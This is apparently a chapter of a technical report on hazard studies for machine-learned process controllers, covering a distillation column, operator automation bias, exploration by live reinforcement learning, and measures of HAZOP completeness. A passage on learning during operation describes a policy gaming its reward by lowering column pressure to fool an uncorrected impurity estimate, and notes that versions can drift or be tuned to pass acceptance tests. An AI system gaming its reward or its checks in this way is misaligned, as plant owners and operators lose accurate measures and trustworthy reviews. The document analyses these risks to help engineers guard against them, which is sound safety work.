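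Mass and energy balances need few new instruments, but they are coarse. If the column takes in 60 tonnes an hour and sends out 25 at the top and 35 at the bottom, and each meter has an error of 1%, the error in the total balance is about 0.74 tonnes an hour. A balance this accurate can show that the column is filling, but it can't be used to check purity, because an extra 0.1 percentage point of impurity in the overhead product is only 0.025 tonnes an hour.

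An energy balance helps more with the blocked tapping. The steam flow indicates how much vapour is rising, and the expected differential pressure can be calculated from the vapour and reflux flows. Meter errors of 1% would shift the result by about 0.8 mbar. A reading of 80 mbar against a calculated 94 mbar would therefore be noticeable, but a drift of 2 mbar might not be, because the hydraulic calculation also has errors.

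Some developers train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. With the confounded data, networks trained only on steam and impurity all learn the slope of +0.5, so they agree and give no warning. If feed composition is also an input, the networks may divide the effect between feed and steam differently and disagree once steam stops following the feed. A novelty detector could also flag that combination of feed and steam values.

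| Check | Blocked or drifting transmitter | Wrong quality estimate | Reversed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | Finds it if the instruments share no cause of failure | A new laboratory sample finds it, perhaps hours later | Shows only the resulting impurity |
| Mass and energy balances | Find large errors | Too coarse for small purity errors | Do not test the model's gain |
| Disagreement between networks | Little use if all receive the same plausible reading | Little use for the same reason | May help if feed composition is an input |

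None of these checks reliably finds a reversed gain before the controller acts on it, but a plant test does. The team should therefore ask for a plant test before commissioning rather than rely on monitoring afterwards.

### How well people catch wrong advice

Worksheets often list the operator as a safeguard, but experiments give reason to doubt that operators will reliably catch wrong automated advice. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose an airport for a diversion. In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover, which the airline also preferred, although Hanover was running out of capacity. Six of the eight pilots who received the recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of eight without AI support. With two other forms of AI support, four of eight and three of eight did so.

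The difference between one and six is statistically significant in the study's one-sided test, but the sample is tiny. The estimated increase is sixfold, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The report uses the term "automation bias" for this tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

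Few experiments appear to have given wrong advice to operators in process control rooms. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had a panel that, before the alarm, gave the root cause of a predicted failure and the steps to follow, while the other worked from on-screen procedures. Comparing such groups can show whether suggestions help, but an experiment must include wrong suggestions to measure how often operators catch them.

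Supervising the column is not much like the pilots' task or the annotation task. A pilot makes one important choice, while the column's controller writes 1,440 setpoints in an eight-hour shift without needing approval. Operators cannot judge each one, so they watch trends and alarms. Markussen and colleagues write that small deviations are hard for people to spot whatever their level of knowledge, which matters most where a plant runs with small margins. They also consider deep insight into the process more important in most cases than insight into how the AI works.

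The annotation result suggests a simple improvement, making estimates easier to check. An operator who sees the last laboratory result, its age and the estimate side by side will question the estimate more often than one who has to order a sample to do so. Whether this would improve detection in a control room is still a guess.

### A column on the worksheet

Adding one row called "plausible but wrong output" to the list would at least keep a team from forgetting the problem. But, like the guide word "wrong", the row would overlap with most of the others, and nobody could work out its consequences without knowing the setpoint, the direction of the error and the plant state.

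Plausibility also depends on the checks in place. A second transmitter on its own tapping makes the blocked-tapping case detectable without changing the controller's output. It is therefore better to treat plausibility as a property any deviation may have and to record it in its own column, as Pumfrey did with detection in SHARD.

The deviation list could have a column headed "first independent sign", meaning the first evidence that does not come from the readings or model behind the wrong output. The team enters the instrument or test that would give the sign and how long it would take. They can enter "operator" only if they also note what the operator would see. If the team finds no sign, or only one that comes after the damage, the deviation is classed as plausible but wrong and needs a preventive action. The column adds work to every row, and a tired team may fill it in carelessly, but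 it stops the team from counting one transmitter as both the controller's input and the safeguard against that input failing.

A reversed gain still deserves a separate row, because it produces a recognisable deviation: the controller moves steam the wrong way and keeps going. For the example column, the entry could read:

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | With the column at 80 mbar and the bottoms product above its impurity target, the controller keeps lowering the steam setpoint, within its range and rate limits |
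| Causes | The training data come from operators who added steam whenever the feed became lighter, so the predictor learned that steam raises bottoms impurity; a stale analyser result below target could produce the same moves |
| Consequences | Bottoms impurity rises with each cut until steam reaches its lower limit of 9 tonnes an hour; off-specification product reaches the storage tank |
| First independent sign | The next laboratory result, up to eight hours later |
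| Safeguards | The range and rate limits slow the fall in steam and stop it at 9 tonnes an hour; the operator sees a normal-looking setpoint and, if the analyser has hung, a normal-looking impurity |
| Actions | Run a steam test before commissioning; compare the signs of the predictor's gains with the physics below and above the flood point; show the age of each analyser result; return control to the operator if an analyser result is too old or if impurity keeps rising after repeated steam cuts |

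## Exploration and learning during operation

Engineers have to plan the steam test that exposes a reversed gain, but a reinforcement-learning controller can collect the same information by itself if its developers let it keep learning in the plant. It does this through exploration, which means making some moves to gather information about their effects rather than always making the move it currently rates best. An exploratory move can be a deviation for the column even when the controller is working as its developers intended.

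### Frozen, retrained, adapted or learning live

Vendors use "learning" for setups that change a policy at very different speeds, so a review team needs to ask what can change from one shift to the next.

| Arrangement | What changes in service | Deviations it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Nothing in the software | Outputs that suited the plant at commissioning but no longer do |
| Periodic offline retraining | Developers replace the network every few weeks or months | Different behaviour anywhere in the operating range; errors learned from faulty records; the wrong version loaded |
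| Adaptation of some parameters | Software adjusts a few numbers, such as the correction to a quality estimate | Adjustment to a false reading; values that wander while the plant is too steady to provide information |
| Reinforcement learning on the live plant | The policy changes while it runs the column | Exploratory moves; lasting errors from faulty readings; lost skill in rare regimes; drift; rewards earned in unintended ways |

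The Imubit patent allows updates every few hours. This counts as offline retraining, but no team could review each version at that pace. A frozen policy can also explore by mistake. Many reinforcement-learning methods train a policy that outputs a mean and a spread, then draw each action at random from that distribution. If nobody switches off the random draw at commissioning, the controller keeps varying its actions on the column at random without learning anything. The fault shows up as differing outputs when the controller is given identical inputs several times.

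### How a controller explores

The simplest mechanism is random choice. The controller usually takes the action it rates highest, but in a small share of cases it picks any allowed action. If that share is 1% and the controller acts once a minute, it makes about 14 random choices a day. Suppose steam is at 10 tonnes an hour and the controller picks evenly between the limits of 9 and 11. The rate limit of 0.2 tonnes an hour a minute would then cut short about 80% of the random moves. (These figures, like all those for the column, are illustrative.)

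A gentler mechanism adds noise to every action. If the noise is normally distributed, it will be more than three standard deviations from the average in about four of the day's 1,440 actions for each setpoint (0.27%). With a standard deviation of 0.1 tonnes of steam an hour, the noise in those four actions exceeds 0.3 tonnes an hour. Developers can cut off the noise at, say, two standard deviations.

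The effect of a large move depends on how long it lasts. An extra 0.3 tonnes of steam an hour would eventually add 2.1 mbar of differential pressure, but if the column responds with a time constant of ten minutes, one minute of extra steam adds only 0.2 mbar. Noise that changes every minute therefore does little harm to a slow process, but developers also learn little from it. They can learn more by using noise that changes slowly. With a correlation of 0.98 from one minute to the next, noise of the same size moves the differential pressure about four times as much.

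Optimism about the unknown is more deliberate. Chan and colleagues' cautious reactor controller subtracted κ times the uncertainty σ from each predicted return μ. An optimistic controller adds it, choosing the action with the highest

$$\mu + \kappa\,\sigma$$

Suppose the controller predicts 100 points for 10.0 tonnes of steam, with an uncertainty of 1, and 96 points for 10.9 tonnes, with an uncertainty of 5. With κ = 2, an optimistic controller adds twice the uncertainty to each prediction, gets 102 and 106, and chooses 10.9 tonnes. A cautious controller subtracts it instead, gets 98 and 86, and chooses 10.0 tonnes. Optimistic exploration wastes fewer moves than random noise and decreases as the uncertainty shrinks, but it moves the process towards the states missing from the training data, including those near the flood point.

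### Exploration compared with a step test

Engineers already disturb plants on purpose when they run step tests. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), in *Smart control, real impact*, list extensive step testing among the drawbacks of APC and say that APC projects typically take seven to eight months. Exploration also disturbs the plant, and it can take longer to measure the same effect. In the steam test described earlier, 36 two-hour steps of 0.15 tonnes an hour measured the effect of steam in three days. With random moves that had a standard deviation of 0.1 tonnes an hour and were also held for two hours each, the same measurement would take about 81 moves, or nearly a week.

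Engineers also run a step test for a limited time. They choose a quiet period, tell the operators what will move, and stop the test if the feed changes. Exploration with constant noise continues at night and during upsets, even after the first week, when it mostly refines an estimate the controller already has. The team can restore some of these protections by giving exploration a schedule, a size limit and stopping conditions.

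### What can go wrong while the policy learns

The most immediate danger is a probing move during an upset. Raising steam by 0.3 tonnes an hour for an hour takes the differential pressure from 80 mbar to about 82. If a feed surge has already taken it to 94, the same move takes it past the flood point of 96. A limit on size alone would either allow both moves or block both.

Faulty data do more lasting damage to a learning controller than to a frozen one. Suppose a blocked tapping holds the differential pressure reading at 80 mbar for eight hours while steam varies. A frozen policy may act wrongly during those hours, but it responds normally again once a technician clears the tapping. A learning policy will also have collected 480 one-minute records in which steam appears to have no effect on differential pressure. These records make up a third of its data if it learns from the last 24 hours.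 If it learns from the last 30 days, they make up only about 1% but stay in the data for longer.

A policy with a short memory also loses skill in regimes that have not occurred recently. The network uses the same parameters for every regime, so training on months of steady running can overwrite what it learned about start-up. If the weight of old data halves every 30 days, data from a start-up six months ago has less than 2% of its original weight. Developers can keep a permanent set of records from rare regimes and mix them into every update, but those records become outdated when the plant changes.

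A controller can drift slowly and still pass every acceptance test. If weekly updates each raise the average differential pressure by 0.05 mbar, and the test accepts any version within 0.5 mbar of the previous one, the average will rise by 2.6 mbar in a year without failing a test. Comparing each version with the one the team reviewed would stop the drift after ten weeks.

Learning on the plant also lets a policy exploit measurement errors. Suppose the reward uses an overhead impurity estimate based on a tray temperature, with no correction for pressure. Lowering the column pressure lowers the boiling temperature, so the estimate falls even if the product is no purer. The policy can learn that lowering the pressure earns a better score than adding reflux. A policy trained in a simulator can learn this only if the simulator reproduces the faulty estimate. The laboratory correction would eventually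 reveal the error, so developers should base the reward on accepted laboratory results where they can, even though they arrive late.

### A review applies to one version

Retraining can change every parameter in a network. Suppose the new version stays within 0.02 tonnes of steam an hour of the old one for 99.9% of the year. The remaining 0.1% is almost nine hours. If those are the hours near flooding, the new version could differ by 0.5 tonnes an hour during them while the average difference over the year stays at about 0.02.

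Parts of the old worksheet remain valid after retraining. The column still floods at 96 mbar, and the trip works as before unless the new policy triggers it more often. Any statement about how the policy behaves needs a new test, and the causes column needs another review because the training data have changed. Qi and colleagues describe development as a spiral in which data from one model's operation can produce the next model. An STPA that covers only operation, like most of those they surveyed, has no entry that prompts a new review when the model is retrained.

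A full hazard study after every update would be excessive. The team could keep a fixed set of plant states from its worksheet, run each new version on them and meet again if any result changes materially. It should also meet after any new input, changed reward or wider output limit, regardless of the results. The set loses its value if developers tune each version to pass it, so the reviewers should withhold some of the states from them.

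### Yokogawa's controllers in Japan and Saudi Arabia

Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, has published several accounts of a reinforcement-learning controller in a working plant. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). FKDPP represents what it has learned with kernel functions rather than a neural network, but the same questions about learning during operation apply.

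Yokogawa (2022) reports that FKDPP controlled a butadiene distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days from 17 January 2022. Operators had been setting two valves by hand because neither the basic loops nor APC could cope with changes in the weather. FKDPP had to hold the liquid level and keep the product on specification while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant kept its interlocks, and the companies planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Yokogawa (2023) reports almost a year of operation, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C and steam use was 40% lower than under manual control.

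Yokogawa trained the FKDPP policy beforehand on a simulator built from the plant's design information. The companies then checked the result against past and live plant data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions satisfied them. *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021), a summary of seven reliability assessments from a liaison council of three Japanese ministries (石油コンビナート等災害防止3省連絡会議), supports this account. It lists simulator data for training and a year of plant data for testing, with outputs restricted to a safe range. At that stage, operators still decided whether to follow each suggestion. The case appears under the names of Yokogawa and JSR, so it is only partly independent evidence.

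Later descriptions make the controller sound more adaptive. Donepudi and colleagues, who all work for the Yokogawa group, call FKDPP "constantly learning", but their diagram shows training in a simulator followed by deployment, and they say its roughly 30 learning iterations took place in simulation. PTQ also mentions 30 trials, for what appears to be the same controller, and says it can learn without past data. A reader could easily conclude that the controller was trained on the column itself. The diagram from Donepudi and colleagues also shows software generating the simulator from two years of process history, including gaps, whereas JSR's simulator was built from design information.

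The accounts also differ on whether the model changed. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. *"A world's first" is now routine*, a Yokogawa customer story with interviews, says a new and more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Perhaps the old model would have worked but the companies replaced it anyway. If so, the 35-day record and most of the year-long record belong to different versions.

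The plant staff quoted in the customer story are enthusiastic, but one recalls operators phoning during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators would have a harder task if the controller also explored, because an unfamiliar move could be skilled control, a deliberate experiment or a fault.

The staff's main reassurance is that they can stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation, or reload the current model if a new one fails. Returning to the DCS means someone has to set those two valves by hand again. In *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook from Japan's economy ministry, the utility Kansai Electric worries that automating routine work at its power stations will erode technical skill, while its response to incidents still depends on veteran staff. A plant that relies on manual fallback should therefore have its operators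 practise manual control.

Yokogawa reports no problems during the field test. If hazardous events occur at a constant rate, a year without one is compatible with a true rate of up to three a year, at 95% confidence. The 840 hours alone are compatible with a rate of up to one every 12 days. The record is good evidence that the controller can run a column, but much weaker evidence about rare hazards.

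At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several FKDPP agents control a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated them and introduced them in three phases, and relied on the existing control system's safety functions. In initial results, the unit used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, but the evaluation was still under way. Later updates are harder with several agents because retraining one changes the conditions in which the others work.

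These accounts don't describe exploration on a live process plant. Donepudi and colleagues refer to "operational refinery environments", but their case study is the butadiene column.

### Learning to cool a data centre

*Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller at a live Google data centre that learned to regulate temperature and airflow after a few hours of exploration. The controller made random moves within a restricted range and fitted a linear model, not a neural network, to the results.

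Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, give Google's own account of a later system that does use neural networks. Every five minutes it predicts how possible actions would affect energy use and discards those it has low confidence in. The software checks the chosen action against the operators' safety constraints, and the local control system checks it again. Operators can return to conventional rules at any time. Energy savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system gained data. This shows how much learning after commissioning can help, but a cooling system has no flood point at which more of the same action suddenly makes the product worse.

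### Safe exploration

Safe-exploration methods try to learn without crossing limits. Standard methods satisfy constraints only on average and, according to Bloor and colleagues, mainly for the finished policy, whereas process plants typically need every step to stay within limits, including during training.

A claim of "zero violations" may apply only to the policy after training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses "strict feasibility" for the requirement that the learned policy break no constraint. It also warns that many methods can significantly violate constraints during training, particularly when they try new states or actions. If a controller learns while running the plant, reviewers have to count those violations too.

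One approach starts from actions known to be safe and widens the set slowly. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) points out that a learner confined to such actions can explore less. In *A deep dive into DRL*, Briskman, who works for the vendor Modcon, proposes an industrial version of this approach. Briskman considers training directly on the live process hardly practical because unvalidated actions can damage equipment. Instead, the plant runs a policy trained in simulation, online analysers record any new states it reaches, and developers use those records to update the simulator before the next round. During training, a penalty discourages states far from the recorded ones.

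Offline retraining also becomes a form of exploration when it is repeated over several rounds. If each round lets the column run 2 mbar higher, five rounds take it from 80 to 90 mbar, even though each policy stays close to the data it was trained on. Reviewers therefore have to specify where the expansion stops.

Other methods intervene at each action. Cao, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, note that overriding unsafe actions makes both operation and learning discontinuous, while soft constraints avoid this but offer limited assurance. An override can also corrupt the data if the learner records the commanded steam flow instead of the flow the column received.

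AutoSafe, a method from Cao and colleagues, builds the intervention into the policy and shifts gradually from performance to safety as risk rises. On the column, a similar design might start reducing steam at 86 mbar and act only on safety at 90 mbar. Cao and colleagues report strong safety enforcement on simulated benchmarks and on a physical cart that balances a pole. The effect of a bad move appears almost at once on the cart but may take many minutes to appear on a column, so the method would need a reliable forecast of flooding.

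A plant can also limit what the learner can change. Brandner and Lucia let reinforcement learning tune an operating recipe and its simple controllers. They say this needs significantly less data than learning the control moves directly. Their recipes broke no limits in simulation, and Chan and colleagues' cautious controller had no failed runs, but both results exclude the violations that learning on a real plant would cause.

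### Freezing the policy

Freezing the policy removes exploration and policy drift and keeps the reviewed version in service, but the plant keeps changing. Suppose the policy holds an average of 87 mbar with a standard deviation of 2, and deposits in the channels that drain the trays lower the flood point from 96 to 91 mbar over two years. The time above the flood point would rise from about two minutes a year to about 200 hours a year, with no change in the software.

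Conventional controllers age too, and experience with the Yokkaichi column suggests that a learned controller can cope with seasons and some maintenance. Still, the column's owners replaced one version of the controller and were working on another. The ministries' summary includes an automatic controller from the refiner ENEOS that must indicate when operation has left its training range, with a limit on how often it may wrongly report familiar conditions. Plant staff can use such an indicator to decide when to review a frozen policy, although it may miss a change if the readings still look normal.

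Retraining without exploration brings back the reversed gain. A frozen policy without random draws sets steam entirely from its inputs, so its records, like those of perfectly consistent operators, contain no steam changes that are independent of those inputs.

For the example column, the best compromise is probably to freeze the policy between reviews and schedule short step tests when the differential pressure is low. Developers can retrain offline on the results and test the new version before loading it. This gives up some of the speed of live learning, but a column that fouls over months seldom needs a new policy within hours. If the plant chooses live learning anyway, the worksheet could include this entry:

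| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | With a feed surge holding the differential pressure at 94 mbar, the controller raises the steam setpoint by 0.3 tonnes an hour for an hour to learn its effect |
| Causes | Exploration has no condition tied to differential pressure; the controller favours uncertain actions, and its uncertainty is greatest near flooding; nobody switched exploration off after commissioning |
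| Consequences | The differential pressure passes 96 mbar and the column floods; the policy then learns from records of an upset it made worse |
| First independent sign | The steam trip at 96 mbar, if it has its own transmitter, which is too late to prevent the upset |
| Safeguards | The range and rate limits allow the move; the 90 mbar alarm is already on because of the surge |
| Actions | Block exploration above 85 mbar, during feed changes and when any reading is marked bad; keep data from faulty instruments out of training; mark exploratory moves on the operator's screen; compare every new version with the reviewed one and keep the reviewed one ready to reload |

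## How much conventional hazard studies miss

A team that has filled in worksheets like these still does not know how many deviations it overlooked. Researchers have tried since the early 1980s to measure this for conventional plants, where teams know the equipment and can look up past accidents. Their results give a rough idea of how much a careful study finds. Several of the faults that were discovered late were in control software.

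### What a list can be complete against

A list of deviations is complete only relative to some other set, such as the 198 cells in the matrix for the example column. A team that works through every cell may still miss a cause, such as the preheater bypass behind an excessive steam setpoint, or may identify the cause but not realise that the lower trays will flood. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues note in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that, in HAZOP generally, a team can pose every deviation and still fail to recognise a cause or consequence of one.

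The hardest standard for judging a hazard study is the accidents that happen later, which nobody can know at the time of the study. Waiting does not help much, because serious accidents are rare. Rushton and colleagues note that about fifteen years of satisfactory operation would not show that a trip is good enough. Fifteen years without an event is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one event every five years.

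Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, define completeness both as the proportion of potential risk sources that the analysis finds and as the proportion of the actual risk that it finds, measured as expected loss. The two results can differ greatly. Suppose a plant has ten hazards, nine with an expected loss of $1,000 a year each and one with $91,000. A team that misses only the $91,000 hazard has found 90% of the hazards but 9% of the risk.

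Both definitions need a total that nobody knows. Taylor and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this. Analysts can compare a method with another that is complete within narrow limits, such as a list of every possible error at each step of a procedure. They can also check the results against case histories from similar plants, or against what happens when the plant runs. Each approach replaces the unknown total with a known list, so the accuracy of the resulting percentage depends on the quality of that list.

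In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) asks whether analysts have thought of everything and, if so, how they know, and says that HAZOP cannot settle these questions. In a later mailing-list post, *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin (2016) quotes Drew Rae's view that completeness within a system is decidable only with a complete and accurate causal model. Developers of a learned controller meet half of this condition, because they can calculate the network's output for any input but have no equally exact model of the column.

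*Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981) sets a more modest requirement that a plant team can meet: analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

### A distillation unit in Denmark

Taylor worked at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and tested these ideas with the chemicals company Grindsted Products. The test plant was a new batch distillation unit of about 5,000 litres that separated methanol from a urethane product. A programmable controller ran it through a fixed sequence of steps, and an operator started each one.

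The team started with a HAZOP based on the drawings. It took about 25 hours of engineers' time and led to 12 changes, roughly half of which the designers would have made later anyway. The team then used action error analysis, going through the operating procedure and considering what would happen if the operator did each step too early, too late, for too long, in the wrong direction, on the wrong object, or not at all. Analysing 15 steps took 45 hours and produced a list of 23 changes.

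The HAZOP missed problems that the action error analysis found, because no operating procedures existed when the HAZOP took place. A HAZOP team looking at a valve might ask whether it could fail open, but would be less likely to ask whether it was still open from the previous step. Taylor and colleagues also found that their HAZOP largely overlooked the purpose of instruments and control devices, and concluded that designers should write down the purpose of every one.

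The HAZOP and the action error analysis found 99% of about 200 hazard sources that were visible on drawings. As a cross-check, three people then spent twenty minutes on a hazard tree, a structured checklist drawn from some 2,000 accident histories. They found one more hazard, which brought the share to 99.5%. Commissioning exposed about twenty others that no drawing showed, so the desk studies had found about 90% overall.

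The 90% figure assumes that no undiscovered hazards remained after commissioning. Taylor and colleagues wrote their report immediately after commissioning and called it a "Half Term Report", because only several years of operation could show how well the analysis had worked. If another twenty hazards had emerged in those years, the figure would have fallen to 83%. The figure is also a count of hazards, so it does not measure how much of the risk came from the 10% that the analysis missed.

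The team's other measure was discrimination, the share of identified hazards that still looked significant after the plant was built. This was also about 90%. Discrimination matters because a team can raise its completeness just by listing every vague possibility, as the language model did with 1,159 hazards for a hiking app.

### Faults that appeared when the controller ran

Several of the late discoveries concerned the control system:

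- A temperature loop had the wrong sign.
- The program let a drain valve change position at only one step, which would have stopped an operator from sending leaking methanol to the drain at other times.
- An interlock stopped the filling of a drum at 100 kg, but liquid left in the pipe took it to 107 kg. The sensor reacted only as the weighing machine's pointer passed 100, so a second press of the button would have started filling again with nothing to stop it.
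- A single failure in an output circuit could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel at any time, even with boiling methanol inside.

The team had found the problem with the bottom valve during the design, but the action sheet was ambiguous. The engineers made some changes that reduced the danger, and nobody completed the solution. The team had also considered whether product might freeze in the condenser and block it. They decided this was not serious because they expected the cooling water to be warm enough. Product froze and blocked the condenser more often than they had expected.

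As these cases show, any completeness figure depends on what counts as "found". Both hazards were listed before commissioning, so on paper they had been found. A review team could instead count only deviations with a completed action, which would give a lower but more useful figure.

Experience at Grindsted also shows the limits of a desk study of a controller. Although engineers could read the program there line by line, some of its faults appeared only in operation. Taylor and colleagues called for better ways to analyse control programs and considered it almost impossible to predict the size of disturbances in control loops before the plant is built. Engineers can check the sign of a conventional loop once, but the sign of a learned policy's response may change with pressure, for example from right at 80 mbar to wrong at 97.

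### Experiments that compare methods

*Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, summarises experiments in which the safety researcher Suokas compared several methods, including HAZOP, using three measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Result for HAZOP |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Hazards one person or team found, against all those found in the experiment | 50% to 100% |
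| Coverage | Hazards the method found, against all those in the experiment that it is meant to look for | 89% |
| Validity | Hazards in accident reports that the method also found, against all those in the reports | 71% |

Reliability reached 100% in only one of three experiments. It dropped to 50% when Suokas also counted the events that might lead to an accident and the permanent weaknesses behind them. Teams therefore agreed more on the hazards than on how they would arise, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on the causes column.

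The gap between 89% and 71% is expected from the definitions, because coverage leaves out anything HAZOP is not designed to find, and those hazards can still cause accidents. In one of the experiments, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, so a plant cannot assume that having one veteran makes a study complete.

A checklist of causes seems to help reviewers find more disturbances. At Grindsted, an earlier HAZOP of a similar unit had recorded 9 disturbances in the parts common to both units. For the new unit, the team printed lists of common causes on its forms and recorded 19 disturbances in the same parts. Taylor and colleagues noticed that the lists were especially useful late in the day, when imagination and patience ran low. Some of the improvement probably came from having studied similar equipment before.

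*Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) compared the results of real HAZOPs in the oil and gas industry with a structured what-if review by "cold eyes", meaning people new to the plant. (PHA stands for process hazard analysis, a general name for such studies.) Its abstract reports a difference in success rates but gives no figures. This design can show hazards that the HAZOP missed, but not those that both reviews missed.

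*Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) draws on more than thirty years of automated HAZOP, including several full-scale validation studies. Adding software to the manual study significantly improved its quality, which suggests that the manual teams had missed some hazards.

Published counts of what HAZOP and STPA each identify on the same process plant are hard to find. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and similar tools rely on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete for plants full of software. The argument is plausible, and the Grindsted controller supports it, but Leveson invented STPA and does not estimate how many hazards HAZOP would miss. Seligmann, Zhao and colleagues, in *Comparing capability of scenario hazard identification methods*, come closest to a direct test. They applied STPA and two methods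 other than HAZOP to the start-up of a heat exchanger, and measured how far interactions between people, plant and procedures contributed to each scenario, not how many scenarios each method missed. A team choosing between HAZOP and STPA for a learned controller therefore has to rely on reasoning about how the methods work.

### The hours most studies leave out

The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, says it has led thousands of HAZOPs and that at several sites it had two equally expert teams study the same unit. It reports that the teams' findings overlapped by 80% and that each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios the other found. The consultancy is describing its own work, without published data, and its figures apply to studies with good drawings, experienced leaders and full coverage of start-up, shutdown and maintenance.

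Most studies do not meet that last condition, according to the same consultancy. It says that more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited neglect non-continuous operation, although 70–80% of major accidents happen during it. Rushton and colleagues' survey of ten offshore operating companies for the UK's safety regulator gives some independent support. The companies handled start-up, shutdown and other unusual modes differently, and the researchers judged some of the procedures deficient.

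Taken at face value, the consultancy's figures imply that a study can find nearly all the scenarios in the mode it examines and still miss most major accidents. If 75% of major accidents happen in non-continuous operation, a team that studies only continuous operation and finds 95% of the major scenarios there has covered 0.25 × 95%, or about 24%, of future major accidents. This assumes that all scenarios are equally likely to lead to an accident. The true share would be somewhat higher because some causes, such as a stuck valve, apply in every mode.

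The hours that a HAZOP team is most likely to skip are also the ones that a learned controller's training data covers least, so the policy has learned least about them. Keeping the controller off during start-up removes part of the problem, but the team then has to study the moment when the operator switches it on.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many hazards a system has if two teams study it separately.

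Suppose two teams review the column's controller. One finds 40 deviations, the other finds 36, and 30 are on both lists. The first team found 30 of the second team's 36, or 83%. If it also found 83% of all the deviations, its 40 imply a total of 48. In general,

$$\hat N = \frac{N_1 N_2}{N_{12}}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers each team found and $N_{12}$ is the number they share. Together the teams found 40 + 36 − 30 = 46, so the estimate is that two deviations remain.

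Caseley and colleagues applied this to a British defence project in which two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a land vehicle. Both worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and spent almost the same time on their early safety work (344 and 350 hours). Independent auditors compared the contractors' hazard lists halfway through the competition and again at the end. The second auditor did not see the first one's results.

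| | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Found by either | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

At the end, each contractor had found about 85–87% of the estimated total, and together they had apparently missed less than one hazard. Caseley and colleagues find this encouraging and suggest that the lists had matured. But halfway through, the contractors had listed 56 hazards, which is more than the final estimate of the total. Some may have disappeared as the designs changed, and others may have merged with neighbouring entries. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what people count as one hazard.

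Matching the lists takes judgement too. One contractor wrote "human error" where the other had separate entries for stress, poor training and poor manuals. In the example with 30 shared deviations, accepting three more matches reduces the estimate from 48 to 43.6, and rejecting three raises it to 53.3.

The contractors also disagreed about severity. They gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, and two ratings were three grades apart, the difference between negligible and catastrophic. Some of these differences were real, since one design used more toxic materials. Still, estimating what share of the risk a study has found requires severity ratings that two teams would agree on.

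### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The formula assumes that each team is as likely to find a deviation the other team missed as one the other team found. Suppose there are really 68 deviations, and 20 of them involve something neither team knows about, such as how a network extrapolates. The teams still find 40 and 36, with 30 in common, and estimate a total of 48.

The overlap between two teams' findings can give too low an estimate of the total even when each team has some chance of finding every deviation. Suppose the controller has 80 possible deviations, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the 40 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 40 hard ones. On average, each team finds 36 easy deviations and 4 hard ones. The teams have about 33 in common, nearly all easy, so the estimated total is about 49. Together they have found about 47, so they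 would conclude that they were almost finished when about 33 deviations were still missing.

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two teams' chances of finding a particular deviation, the estimate comes out at roughly

$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{\bar p_1\,\bar p_2}{\bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \operatorname{cov}(p_1, p_2)}$$

where *N* is the true total, the bars denote averages over all deviations, and the covariance is positive when both teams find the same things easy. In the example, the average chances are 0.5 and the covariance is 0.16, which gives 80 × 0.25/0.41, or 49. The error can also go the other way. If one team consists of process engineers and the other of machine-learning specialists, each may find what the other overlooks, and the estimate will then be too high.

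The same reasoning applies to the consultancy's two teams. If each team has a 5% chance of missing a major scenario, and they miss scenarios independently, they would both miss only one major scenario in 400. The teams had similar expertise and used the same method, so the true proportion is probably higher.

### Several chances to find one scenario

Defenders of HAZOP can reply that one study gives the team several chances to recognise the same scenario. A loss of cooling may come up as "no flow" in the water line, "high temperature" in the condenser and "high pressure" in the column. Rushton and colleagues describe this redundancy as a strength that allows "two bites of the cherry". If a scenario comes up four times and the team has a 50% chance of recognising it each time, the chance of missing it every time is about 6%.

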